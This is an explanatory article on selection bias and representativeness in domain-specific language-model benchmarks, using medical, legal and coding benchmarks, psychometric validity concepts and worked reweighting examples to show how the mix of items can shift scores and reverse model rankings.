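# Selection bias and representativeness in domain-specific benchmarks for language models

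## What would it mean for a benchmark to represent a field of work?

A benchmark for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a set of questions or tasks, called *items*. Each item has a reference answer, or a grading rule where no single answer is right, and the benchmark score is usually the average over all items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. One of its examples is GSM8K, where the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the reference answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

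A domain-specific benchmark is meant to measure competence in a field of work. MedQA, a standard benchmark in medicine, consists of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. Other benchmarks use tasks closer to actual work. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health benchmarks, includes HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases in which a model writes the next reply to a clinician, and CHI-Bench, with 75 cases from American health care administration, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.

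People read a benchmark score as a measure of how well a model performs in the whole field. In a 2026 comparison by researchers at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, which the German technology site heise online described in *Medicine*, Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of MedQA questions correctly. A hospital manager who sees that figure will probably take it to show how well Gemini handles medicine, not just a set of exam questions. Whether that inference is justified depends largely on how the questions were selected.

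### From doctors' questions to a score

A benchmark's *target population* is the set of tasks someone wants to learn about from the score, in the proportions in which they come up. One example is the questions doctors ask AI tools while treating patients. Nobody has a complete list of these questions, so a researcher needs a *sampling frame*, a list or source to pick items from, and then grades a model's answers to those items.

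*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) documents each of these steps. The frame was the more than seven million queries that American physicians typed into OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool that answers clinical questions with references, during one week in June 2026. The researchers removed anything that might identify a patient, follow-up questions, queries in other languages, and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. They then drew 100 questions in each of 36 medical specialties, half with patient information and half without. Each specialty is a *stratum* (plural *strata*), one category of tasks within the target population. A language model lightly reworded the questions. Physicians then compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them, and 620 questions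 from 30 specialties received at least one rating.

The score was a "win difference", the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points. Among the three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near zero and GPT-5.5 scored -21.1. None of the authors work for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran it and paid the raters.

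The sampling frame can differ from the target population because doctors choose which tool to ask. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases. If many doctors do the same, the OpenEvidence log contains too many look-ups and too few tricky cases, and careful sampling from the log will not recover the missing cases. Feng and colleagues raise this concern themselves.

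The way items are chosen from the frame can also make a benchmark less representative. The OpenEvidence study excluded follow-up questions and requests for help with documentation, but clinicians asked for both in *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected their questions through a website where they picked the better of two models' answers. Only about a third of the questions resembled the factual recall of an exam. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, some asked for help with documentation or with explaining things to patients, and about 20% of the conversations ran over several turns. *MedArena* also has a frame problem, because its 357 users volunteered for a site built to compare models and may have asked different questions there than they would on a ward.

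A benchmark's score may be based on only some of the items chosen for it. Feng and colleagues' survey went to 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed it. A question counted only if a physician in the right specialty rated it, which reduced the set from 3,600 questions to 620 and removed six specialties.

The NYU Langone study also used real questions from doctors, but it reached the opposite ranking, with general-purpose models ahead of OpenEvidence. Its 100 real queries came from the hospital system's own installation of GPT, according to heise online. The difference between the two frames may well explain some of the reversal, as Rodman's habits would predict, but something else must also contribute, because the studies disagree even on the questions both took from HealthBench, an existing public benchmark. On those questions, Feng and colleagues still found OpenEvidence ahead on accuracy,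 by a smaller 14.1 points, while the NYU team found the general-purpose models ahead. Grading is an obvious candidate. The NYU team had a panel of AI models mark the HealthBench answers, and had 12 physicians score the answers to the real queries one at a time. The two teams also tested partly different model versions. Nobody has isolated how much of the reversal the frames explain, and the NYU queries are not public.

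### Selection bias and the errors that resemble it

*Selection bias* is a systematic gap between a model's benchmark score and the score it would get on the target population, caused by how the items were chosen. Other faults that can make a score misleading need different repairs.

Sampling error comes from chance in which items are drawn. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 randomly drawn items right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. With 10,000 items, it would run from about 79% to 81%. Adding items does not reduce selection bias. Ten thousand simple look-ups contain no more tricky cases than a hundred do, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies this to professional work, arguing that extra items improve precision within the tested operation, but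 that a claim about professional tasks requires a sample of those tasks, drawn by a written rule.

Official statistical guidance only partly addresses representativeness. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because it allows for chance in which questions were drawn, and two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy without differing significantly on generalized accuracy. The wider interval does not account for selection bias, because if every item is an exam question, the "similar questions" are other exam questions. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business AI systems, is unusually explicit about this limit. Its intervals refer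 to other tasks that its own generating procedure might have produced, and the paper disclaims any inference to the population of business tasks in the world.

Wrong reference answers are a separate fault from selection bias. A team could remove selection bias by testing a model on every task in the target population and still mark correct answers as wrong.

Even such a complete test would still be open to *contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. However well a question was chosen, the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. After the NYU study, OpenEvidence's cofounder Daniel Nadler complained of an "obvious data contamination issue" with MedQA and HealthBench. He had an interest in the matter because his product had lost, but the concern is common, and Bean and colleagues warn that reusing existing material makes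 contamination more likely. Selection bias and contamination often occur together, since public exam questions are easy to collect, which invites selection bias, and easy to scrape into a training set.

### Coverage is not representativeness

*Coverage* is the share of a field's categories that have at least a stated number of items. *Representativeness* is how closely the items match the target population of work in their proportions and character.

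A test can cover every disease in a catalogue without matching how often a clinic sees each one, and it can match those proportions while leaving many diseases out. Suppose a test-writer writes one item for each of 200 diseases, so that coverage is complete at a threshold of one item per disease. If ten of those diseases account for 60% of a clinic's appointments, they still make up only 5% of the score. A model that handles those ten superbly and the rest badly will do poorly on the test but serve the clinic well at most appointments. Suppose instead that the test-writer draws 200 appointments at random from the clinic's calendar. The proportions will be about right, but if the other 190 diseases share the remaining appointments evenly, about 125 of them will not appear at all, which makes the test a bad one for a clinic worried about missing rare diseases.

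People use the word "representative" for both designs. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed its uses in 1979 and found six, as *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) recounts. One is a miniature of the population, and another is coverage of the population. A third is unsupported praise for the data, which doesn't commit the writer to any specific claim.

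Feng and colleagues drew 100 questions from every specialty, a design that favors coverage. Of the 36 specialties, 30 (83%) had at least one rated question. The design suits anyone who wants results for small specialties, but a plain average then gives these specialties more weight than their share of real queries would. Reweighting can correct for this by counting items more or less so that the categories match their shares in the target population. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes two scores that the same run can yield, one for the observed mix of tasks and one for a stated target population. Reweighting works only for categories that the run contains, so it cannot recover the six specialties without a rating.

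Weighting also cannot correct for items that are unlike real cases. A benchmark could give heart failure the right share of its items and still present each case as a tidy paragraph with every relevant fact and nothing else. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared MedQA's case descriptions with real clinical notes and found that the notes contained many more medical concepts, a good part of them irrelevant to the decision.

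### What psychological testing already worked out

Psychologists faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to justify a test, two of which apply to benchmarks almost unchanged.

*Content validity* is the degree to which a test's items represent the whole subject that the test claims to measure. According to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), a tester establishes it by defining a "universe" of items and then sampling systematically within it. The order matters because a tester who collects the items first can then describe a universe that makes any collection look like a fair sample.

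*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts or matches an outcome outside the test. The tester correlates test scores with an independent measure of the same subjects, taken either later (predictive validity) or at about the same time (concurrent validity). The content of the test need not matter. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. An exam-based benchmark could likewise look nothing like hospital work and still rank models by their usefulness there, but this would have to be shown empirically.

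Alaa and colleagues describe both kinds of evidence for MedQA. Testing content validity would mean comparing the medical concepts in the benchmark with those in a patient population's health records, and treating the more prevalent concepts as more relevant. They also found that MedQA's tasks emphasize diagnosis over treatment. Testing criterion validity would mean checking whether accuracy on MedQA predicts accuracy on real patients' cases.

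Cronbach and Meehl also described construct validity, for qualities such as anxiety where no universe of items and no outside criterion is fully adequate. "Medical reasoning" is arguably such a quality. Four decades later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick combined the separate types of validity into one and insisted that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. On his view, it makes little sense to call MedQA valid or invalid. The same score could be taken to mean that a model knows the material on the licensing exam or that it is ready to work on a hospital ward, and the evidence may support one interpretation without the other. Messick also held that relevant tasks are not enough, because a test made up entirely of them can still leave out important parts of the field, a fault he called construct underrepresentation.

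### Representative of what?

Messick wanted tests to sample a field by "functional importance", which he noted could mean either what people do in the job or what distinguishes experts from everyone else. For hospital doctors, the first reading would produce a test full of routine prescribing, and the second a test full of puzzling diagnoses.

The right mix of tasks also depends on who commissions the benchmark. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system has reason to weight tasks by how often they come up among its own patients, so a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic need different mixes. A regulator has more reason to weight by harm. A type of dosing question that comes up twice a year may deserve more items than a thousand harmless look-ups if a wrong answer can kill. A model developer may care about economic value, in which case insurance paperwork could count for more than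 dosing questions or look-ups. All three could start from the same records and reasonably end up with different benchmarks.

Benchmark designers also choose how much of the work counts as one task. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gives a model a virtual patient, and the model has to take the history, order the examinations and record a diagnosis within a fixed number of turns. Across 333 such tasks, the best of 31 models reached 90.7% accuracy on the diagnosis, but every model completed fewer than 30% of the tasks in full. Some of that drop may occur because the chance of failure accumulates over several steps. A model with an 80% chance of success on each of five independent steps would complete all five only 33% of the time. The full-task figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants a system to conduct the consultation, while diagnostic accuracy is closer to what matters for a doctor who only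 wants a diagnosis and will do the rest.

A benchmark can be representative only of a population that its makers have stated, and an accurate statement tends to be narrower than the name of a field. For the OpenEvidence study, the population would be roughly the opening questions about clinical decisions that American physicians typed in English into one tool during one week of June 2026, with the mix of specialties determined by who answered a survey.

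## Where do the questions come from, and what does each source leave out?

Benchmark makers can define a field of work and then look for questions that fit it, or they can start from questions they already have. In a November 2025 review, Bean and colleagues recorded how often each happens. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark. Experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. They noted where each benchmark's questions came from and how its makers had chosen them.

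The review distinguishes four methods of choosing items. Many benchmarks combine several, so the shares in the third column add up to more than 100%.

| Method | How the makers choose items | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | They take what is readily available | 39.3% (27.0% on another reading) | 12.3% |
| Targeted | They define a space of tasks and pick items within it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
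| Criterion | They take items from a larger set according to stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | They define a space of tasks and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Bean and colleagues give inconsistent totals for convenience sampling. In the results, they report that 12.3% of benchmarks used it exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which makes 39.3%, but in the recommendations they put the total at 27.0%. The published percentages are compatible with either total, but the reviewers' data favor 39.3%. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, displays entries for 44 benchmarks, of which 18 (41%) used convenience sampling, 8 of them exclusively. The 44 are not a random selection from the review, so this evidence is not conclusive. The 27.0% in the recommendations probably omits the benchmarks that used convenience sampling exclusively.

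Unreliable labels are a bigger problem than the choice between 27% and 39%. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their answers on sampling method overlapped by only 37.8% on average. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The shares in the table are therefore rough. They also describe conference papers, only about a quarter of which concern a specific application such as law or finance. Benchmarks that companies release themselves, or that appear in medical and legal journals, are mostly absent.

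The labels also don't show whether a sample suits its purpose. LINGOLY, which Bean built with other colleagues from linguistics olympiad puzzles, relied purely on convenience sampling. That was a sensible choice because the puzzles concern extinct or little-used languages, so a solver has to reason from the examples provided, which is the skill LINGOLY is meant to test. The reviewers coded a slang benchmark as a random sample, but its sentences come from film subtitles, so they represent how characters talk in films, which may differ from how people talk in everyday life.

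### Exams

A licensing exam has to separate candidates who are ready to practise from those who are not, so its writers have little reason to test anything nearly every candidate can do. Medical graduates can generally remember what a patient told them ten minutes ago, and they give the same answer when a question is reworded. Exam writers can assume these abilities in people, but we can't assume them in a language model. Bean and colleagues point out that human exams rarely repeat a question in different words, although models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording.

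Bean and colleagues' other example is AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It bans calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A student who solves the problems could presumably also solve them with more awkward numbers, given a calculator or more time. The language models that Bean and colleagues had in mind struggled with large numbers, so a good AIME score would not have predicted how well they did on problems that use them.

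A written exam is also only one part of how a profession admits people. Before doctors practise alone, supervisors watch them examine patients, talk to families and decide when to call for help. The exam can leave out these skills because supervisors assess them separately. A model that takes only the exam skips that assessment, so its benchmark score doesn't measure how well it would do on those skills.

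Exams are popular for good reasons, though. Examining boards pay specialists to write and check the questions, and each question has a clear answer that a computer can grade at almost no cost. Human results are available for comparison. Boards also commonly work from a *blueprint*, a plan that sets how many questions each category will get before anyone writes them. Many benchmarks have no comparable plan. But a benchmark keeps the exam's proportions only if it uses whole exam papers. If its makers collect loose practice questions from the internet, the mix depends on what people happened to post.

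The defence works best for claims about knowledge. If a model fails questions about drug interactions that newly qualified doctors can answer, that is a good reason to distrust it with prescriptions. Passing the exam is much weaker evidence that the model can do the job, because that inference was developed for humans, who already have the abilities the exam doesn't test.

### Textbooks and casebooks

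Textbook cases usually come with an expert's discussion, so a benchmark built from them can test how a model reasons about treatment or follow-up as well as whether it picks the right option. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) takes all of its 5,188 items from such books, including *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a companion to the American manual of mental disorders, and *100 Cases in Psychiatry*. The items come in eleven formats, from naming a diagnosis to revising a plan as new information arrives.

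Textbook authors choose cases that teach something, such as a patient with every classic symptom of a disorder, or one with a disorder that most students will never otherwise meet. Another patient with moderate depression, poor sleep and a half-finished course of tablets teaches very little, although a clinic might see several in a week. Casebooks therefore tend to contain too many classic cases and too many rare ones. Fouda and colleagues praise the scenarios in two of their sources as "high-yield", a study-guide term for material worth the time spent learning it. The term doesn't indicate how often a psychiatrist meets such a patient.

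The casebook author has also already done part of the diagnostic work by choosing which details of the patient's history to include and, usually, settling on a diagnosis that the discussion could explain. Patients who remain puzzling after a year of treatment are probably rarer in casebooks than in clinics.

Fouda and colleagues defend their choice mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Many earlier mental-health datasets used social media posts in which people describe self-diagnosed symptoms. Others used small collections of clinical interviews or model-generated dialogues. A casebook that experts wrote and checked is clearly a better source of correct answers, since a Reddit post, for example, doesn't come with a reliable diagnosis. But having better answers doesn't show that the mix of patients resembles the mix in anyone's practice.

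Fouda and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The benchmark excludes child and adolescent psychiatry, psychotherapy and counselling. Physical illnesses that can look like psychiatric ones, such as thyroid disease, appear in some cases but not systematically. The benchmark also does not assess how well a model manages a conversation turn by turn, which is a large omission because psychiatrists get much of their information by talking to patients. Fouda and colleagues intend the benchmark only for comparing models and state that regulatory use would require a substantial expansion. The use of textbooks as a source is much easier to defend within those limits.

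### Court decisions and other public records

Court decisions contain real facts and an outcome that a judge reached independently of the benchmark's makers. They are also dated, so a tester can limit contamination by choosing decisions published after a model's training ended. Few other sources provide as much material with these features.

A court decision exists only if a problem turned into a dispute and the dispute reached a judge. Lawyers spend much of their time on work meant to prevent disputes, such as drafting contracts and advising clients on what a regulation allows. When a dispute does arise, parties who expect the same result have a good reason to settle, because a trial would cost them money without changing much. The disputes that reach a judge will therefore include a disproportionate number in which the two sides disagreed about who would win. Not all courts publish every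 decision, so a collection may also leave out some of the disputes that judges decided.

This bias can lower a model's score as well as raise it. If courts see mostly close cases, a model may do worse at predicting judgments than at answering the routine questions that clients bring to a lawyer. A legal benchmark built on judgments could then underestimate how well the model gives everyday advice, while not measuring its drafting at all.

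Public sources in other fields also have gaps. Public financial reports come mostly from companies that have to publish them, which leaves out most small firms. Public code comes from open-source projects, which leaves out a great deal of private commercial software. According to its Hugging Face entry, a benchmark on scientific figures used papers from a preprint server because they were accessible and had open licences. Its makers acknowledge there that this choice may have reduced the diversity of scientific disciplines. Anyone can at least check a benchmark built from public sources against those sources, which is rarely possible with hospital records or a law firm's files.

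### Earlier benchmarks

In the review, 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from an earlier benchmark, and 7.7% take their items from nowhere else. (Bean and colleagues elsewhere give 38.2% for benchmarks and human exams together, and Bean and colleagues repeat that figure in a short summary of the review. It cannot be the combined share if earlier benchmarks alone account for 42.6%.)

LawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, shows how a benchmark can inherit gaps from the datasets it reuses. According to the reviewers' notes, most of its tasks come from three existing datasets: CAIL, JEC-QA and LEVEN. CAIL consists of criminal judgments, and JEC-QA consists of questions from the national judicial exam. LawBench therefore has the limits of both court records and exams, and a user who looks only at its name and score will not notice them.

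A benchmark built from earlier ones usually adds a selection of its own. MINT, which tests whether models improve when they receive feedback, has 586 items from eight earlier benchmarks, selected from tasks that benefit from several rounds of interaction. The reviewers coded MINT as a random sample. The final draw may have been random, but it could include only tasks already chosen for the eight benchmarks. SWT-Bench, in which models write tests for reported software bugs, takes its bugs from the older benchmark SWE-bench and so covers only Python, a limitation the SWT-Bench paper states. Such limitations aren't always stated, and one reviewer complained that another benchmark's paper barely explained the dataset it modified.

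Reusing questions is still reasonable in some designs. MINT compares the same model on the same items with and without feedback, so a skewed choice of items matters less than it would for a claim about the model's programming ability, though it still matters if feedback helps more on some kinds of task than on others. Reuse also lets researchers compare new results with old ones, and earlier users may have found many of the errors in the questions. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers analyse the original's known weaknesses and report scores on both the original and modified versions. This would at least show what the modification changed, although the two versions may share the same gaps.

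### Questions written by experts

If no suitable archive exists, someone has to write the questions. The most common source in the review is the benchmark's own authors, who wrote at least some of the items themselves in 43.3% of cases. They are often computer scientists, and a computer scientist's questions about nursing or tax law reflect how the work looks from outside.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Its 48,562 criteria for judging a model's replies were written by 262 physicians, who between them had practiced in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. The conversations came partly from language models and partly from people trying to make a model fail, and OpenAI favored difficult ones. The physicians therefore had more influence on what counts as a good reply than on which conversations were included.

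What doctors look for in an answer can vary a lot. A physician in a large city hospital may give credit for recommending a scan, while one in a rural clinic may want to know what to do when the nearest scanner is a day away. The 262 physicians came from 60 countries, but even if they were spread evenly, which is unlikely, there would be only four or five per country and about ten per specialty. They also had to be willing to spend time on a project for an AI company, so they may be more interested in technology than their colleagues and may differ from them in what they would ask a model or accept from it.

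Experts who write whole questions also introduce bias through what they remember. A doctor trying to think of a good test case is more likely to recall the patient who nearly died of a missed diagnosis than the twenty who needed a repeat prescription. Asking for "typical" cases probably helps, but the result still depends on the doctor's impression of what is typical.

However, experts can write about situations that leave no public record, such as a conversation with a worried relative. They can also follow a blueprint, which lets benchmark makers choose the mix of questions instead of accepting whatever an archive holds. New questions are less likely to be contaminated, which is one reason Bean and colleagues prefer them to reused ones. Makers can also measure recruitment bias and partly correct it by reporting who took part and looking for more people from the missing groups, which nobody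 can do for an exam archive.

### User logs

A log of real requests contains questions that somebody wanted answered. In *From Conversation to Evaluation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied what software developers ask, using WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted a sample of the conversations about software development into eight kinds of task. Requests for knowledge made up 39.6% of the sample and requests to write code 32.3%.

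Zhang and colleagues then read 3,098 of the knowledge conversations. Only 851, or 27.5%, concerned a particular piece of code. The others were about topics such as system design, databases and computer architecture. Existing benchmarks of developers' knowledge had concentrated on understanding code, so the log revealed a gap that their makers might never have noticed. Finding such gaps is the best argument for using logs.

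But a log records only what current users choose to ask. A developer who has seen a model botch a database migration may stop asking about migrations, and the log will then contain fewer of the requests the model fails on, much as the OpenEvidence log may lack doctors' tricky cases. WildChat's collectors offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep the conversations, which probably appealed more to students and hobbyists than to engineers whose employers forbid them to share code. The conversations also date from before many developers began giving whole tasks to coding agents.

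Raw requests are also hard to grade. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each of 1,000 of the knowledge conversations had a single correct answer that evidence could support and that would not change over time. 17.1% did. Many recorded answers were wrong, and many questions had several good answers.

To get around this, Zhang and colleagues used the conversations as raw material for SimpleDevQA, their benchmark in English, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4o mini turned each of 3,000 randomly drawn conversations into search queries, which led to ten web pages per conversation. A language model then wrote question-and-answer pairs from the conversation and the pages. Of the 9,000 pairs, 5,529 passed checks by models and people. They describe the result as built from real user queries, though it would be more accurate to say that a model wrote the questions on topics supplied by users. For example,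 a developer's request for advice on choosing a database could become a question about the default setting of one database product, which isn't what the developer wanted to know.

The random draw at the start is still a strength of SimpleDevQA because it ties the topics to what people asked. It is harder to tell how well the final 5,529 questions preserve the original mix of topics, because each later check could have removed some topics more often than others.

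### Questions written by models

Language models wrote at least some of the items in 31.2% of the reviewed benchmarks. This is useful in fields with confidential records, because a model can invent a patient with a rare disease in seconds without putting a real patient's privacy at risk. A model can also produce the controlled variations that Bean and colleagues want, such as the same question in five phrasings, which human exams lack.

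Questions written by a language model reflect its training data and writing style. A model trained on thousands of textbook descriptions of a heart attack, and few confused accounts from frightened patients, will tend to write the textbook version. Its cases are also likely to be tidier than real ones. If the same model supplies the reference answers without outside evidence, some may be wrong, and a stronger model may lose points for correct answers that don't match them. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their model web pages to work from and having two people verify each answer.

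Human checking is better at removing bad items than at finding missing topics. In FOFO, a benchmark of whether models can follow the required format of documents such as medical forms, GPT-4 wrote the 494 items and people validated them. A checker can reject a form that no hospital would use, but is much less likely to notice a form that GPT-4 left out, because the checker sees only the items GPT-4 wrote.

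When models generate new questions from existing ones, they can also multiply the bias of the original source. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of benchmarks use synthetic examples to increase their size, and they warn that the new items may be no more representative than the old. Suppose a team has a model write ten variants of each of 100 exam questions. The resulting 1,000 items cover the same 100 situations, so anyone who calculates the sampling error as if they were independent will greatly underestimate it. Fouda and colleagues object to synthetic dialogues in psychiatry for a related reason, especially when another model does the grading. A careful specification can in principle keep a model from repeating its usual patterns, but the quality of the benchmark then depends on the specification, which has to come from somewhere other than the model.

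### Combining sources

About two-thirds of the benchmarks in the review draw on more than one source. This reduces bias only if the sources have different gaps. Insurance paperwork is rare in both textbook cases and exam questions, so combining the two does little to fill that gap. Adding expert-written questions to a user log is more promising, because the experts can supply tasks that users have given up on or never thought to try.

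A mixed benchmark also needs a weight for each part, and it is convenient to weight them all equally. LawBench has 500 items for each of its 20 tasks, so each task determines 5% of the average, regardless of how much of a lawyer's time that kind of work takes. Two of the tasks, which together make up 10% of the score, test memorised legal knowledge, and the reviewer who coded LawBench judged that these tasks do not reflect real work at all.

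## How far can the mix of questions change a score or a ranking?

The mix of questions matters because models are better at some kinds of work than others. If each model did equally well on all 20 LawBench tasks, its average would be the same under any weights, and LawBench's equal weights would do no harm.

Suppose a medical benchmark has three kinds of question: diagnosis, treatment and paperwork. Its makers took most of the questions from exams, so 70% are about diagnosis. At the clinic that wants to use a model, paperwork is the largest category. The two models' accuracies below are invented.

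| | Diagnosis | Treatment | Paperwork | Score with benchmark shares | Score with clinic shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Share of clinic's work | 30% | 30% | 40% | | |
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 82% | 68% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 75% | 78.5% | 76.5% |

Model A leads by 3.5 points on the benchmark and trails by 8.5 points in the clinic only because the two have different shares of each kind of task. Every reference answer is correct, neither model has seen the items before, and each model performs each kind of task as well in the clinic as on the benchmark.

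To put this generally, let bₕ be the share of stratum h in the benchmark, wₕ its share in the target population, and aₕ the model's accuracy on it. The benchmark score is Σ bₕaₕ and the score on the target population is Σ wₕaₕ. The bias is the difference:

bias = Σ (bₕ − wₕ) · aₕ

For Model A, this is 0.4 × 90 − 0.1 × 70 − 0.3 × 50 = 14 points. For Model B, it is 0.4 × 80 − 0.1 × 75 − 0.3 × 75 = 2 points. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI paper about testing search systems, derives the same formula.

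The bias does not depend on the number of items. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 100,000 would cut the standard error of Model A's 82% from about 1.2 points to 0.12 but leave the bias at 14 points. The usual 95% interval can also understate the variation due to chance. Klearman and colleagues point out that if a benchmark leaves out the categories where a system does unusually well or badly, the remaining results vary less than results across the whole field would.

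### When the bias is large, and when it reverses a ranking

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so any excess weight on one category is missing from the others. In the example, diagnosis has 40 percentage points too many, and treatment and paperwork together have 40 too few. The bias can't exceed this misplaced weight multiplied by the gap between the model's best and worst categories. The limit is 0.4 × 40 = 16 points for Model A and 0.4 × 5 = 2 points for Model B. A model that is about equally good in every category will get roughly the right score even from a badly skewed benchmark.

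This also means the bias in scores tends to shrink as models improve. If a model's accuracy is between 90% and 100% in every category, the same misplaced weight can shift its score by at most 4 points. But strong models are often only a point or two apart, so a small bias may still put them in the wrong order.

The order can change only if each model is better in at least one category, because a model that led in all three would win under any shares. Here, Model A is 10 points ahead of Model B on diagnosis, 5 behind on treatment and 25 behind on paperwork. The wrong model could also win on a less skewed benchmark. If the benchmark's shares moved steadily towards the clinic's, the models would tie at about 58% diagnosis, 23% treatment and 19% paperwork. That is less than a third of the way, so correcting half of the mismatch would be enough to get the right winner, but correcting a quarter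 would not.

A similar limit applies when items differ by degree rather than by category. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the benchmark can distort the gap between two models by at most L × W, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty and W is the average distance items would have to move along the scale to match the target mix. If one model's true lead is larger than L × W, the benchmark cannot reverse their order.

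Sun and colleagues calculated W for 25 benchmarks, using an even spread of difficulty as the target. It was at least 0.10 for ten of them, including MedQA at 0.157. If the gap between two models changes with difficulty at a rate of no more than 50 points over the full scale, MedQA's mix of questions could distort that gap by up to about 8 points. But they propose the even spread only as a default for people who know nothing about the mix they want. A clinic's questions may well be mostly easy, and a benchmark with an even spread would then overrepresent hard questions.

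### What happened when researchers changed the mix

The worked example shows what is possible. Published experiments provide less direct evidence of how much scores move on actual benchmarks than a reader might assume from their headline numbers.

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested between 8 and 14 models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation on each of four general benchmarks. The tasks were judging whether one text follows from another (ANLI), predicting what happens next in a described event (HellaSwag), answering multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA), and summarizing news stories (CNN/Daily Mail). The researchers gave every item a random weight, recalculated the scores, and repeated this 100,000 times per benchmark. Scores moved by up to 10% on the first three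 benchmarks and up to 3% on the summaries. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings, while reversals almost never occurred on CNN/Daily Mail.

The 10% figure is weaker evidence of selection bias than it looks, because weighting items independently in this way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for simulating sampling error. With 1,000 to 1,200 items per benchmark and accuracies of 50% to 80%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.6 points. The most extreme of 100,000 draws should be 5 to 7 points from the centre in each direction. If the 10% is the full range, as the paper's wording suggests, chance alone would produce about that much. The swaps on ANLI mainly show that its top two models were almost tied. Selection bias differs from sampling error because it changes the weight of a whole category at once, so the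 effects on individual items don't cancel out.

Ailem and colleagues also tried weights that were not independent. They grouped items that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then tried three schemes: giving more weight to items typical of their group, giving more weight to atypical items, and scoring only one representative item per group. Some models changed rank by as many as five places. This is better evidence that structure within a benchmark affects rankings, although scoring only the representatives also adds noise by shrinking the test. None of the weights were based on how often each kind of question comes up in real use.

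Kovatchev and Lease (2024) changed the mix more systematically in *Benchmark Transparency*. They used published predictions from 125 models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and trained ten models of their own on MNLI, which resembles ANLI. They measured six features of each item, such as its length, then sorted the items by one feature at a time and cut them into ten equal slices. They compared each model's F1 scores across the slices. On SQuAD, F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer.

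| Feature of the items | Spread of scores across slices, SQuAD | Spread, MNLI | Slices with a significantly different ranking, SQuAD | Same, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12.5 points | 21.0 points | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Power to separate strong from weak models | 10.6 | 7.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ambiguity (for a model in training) | 8.3 | 4.9 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Disagreement among human annotators | 6.6 | 7.7 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
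| Unusual wording | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Length | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Random slices, for comparison | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 |

The spread is a standard deviation. Changing the mix of questions affected rankings less than scores overall, but features with similar effects on scores could affect rankings differently. On SQuAD, ambiguity and annotator disagreement had similar effects on scores, but disagreement changed the ranking in three times as many slices as ambiguity did. Two of the best models on SQuAD both scored 90 overall, but one seemed to do better on easy items and the other on hard ones.

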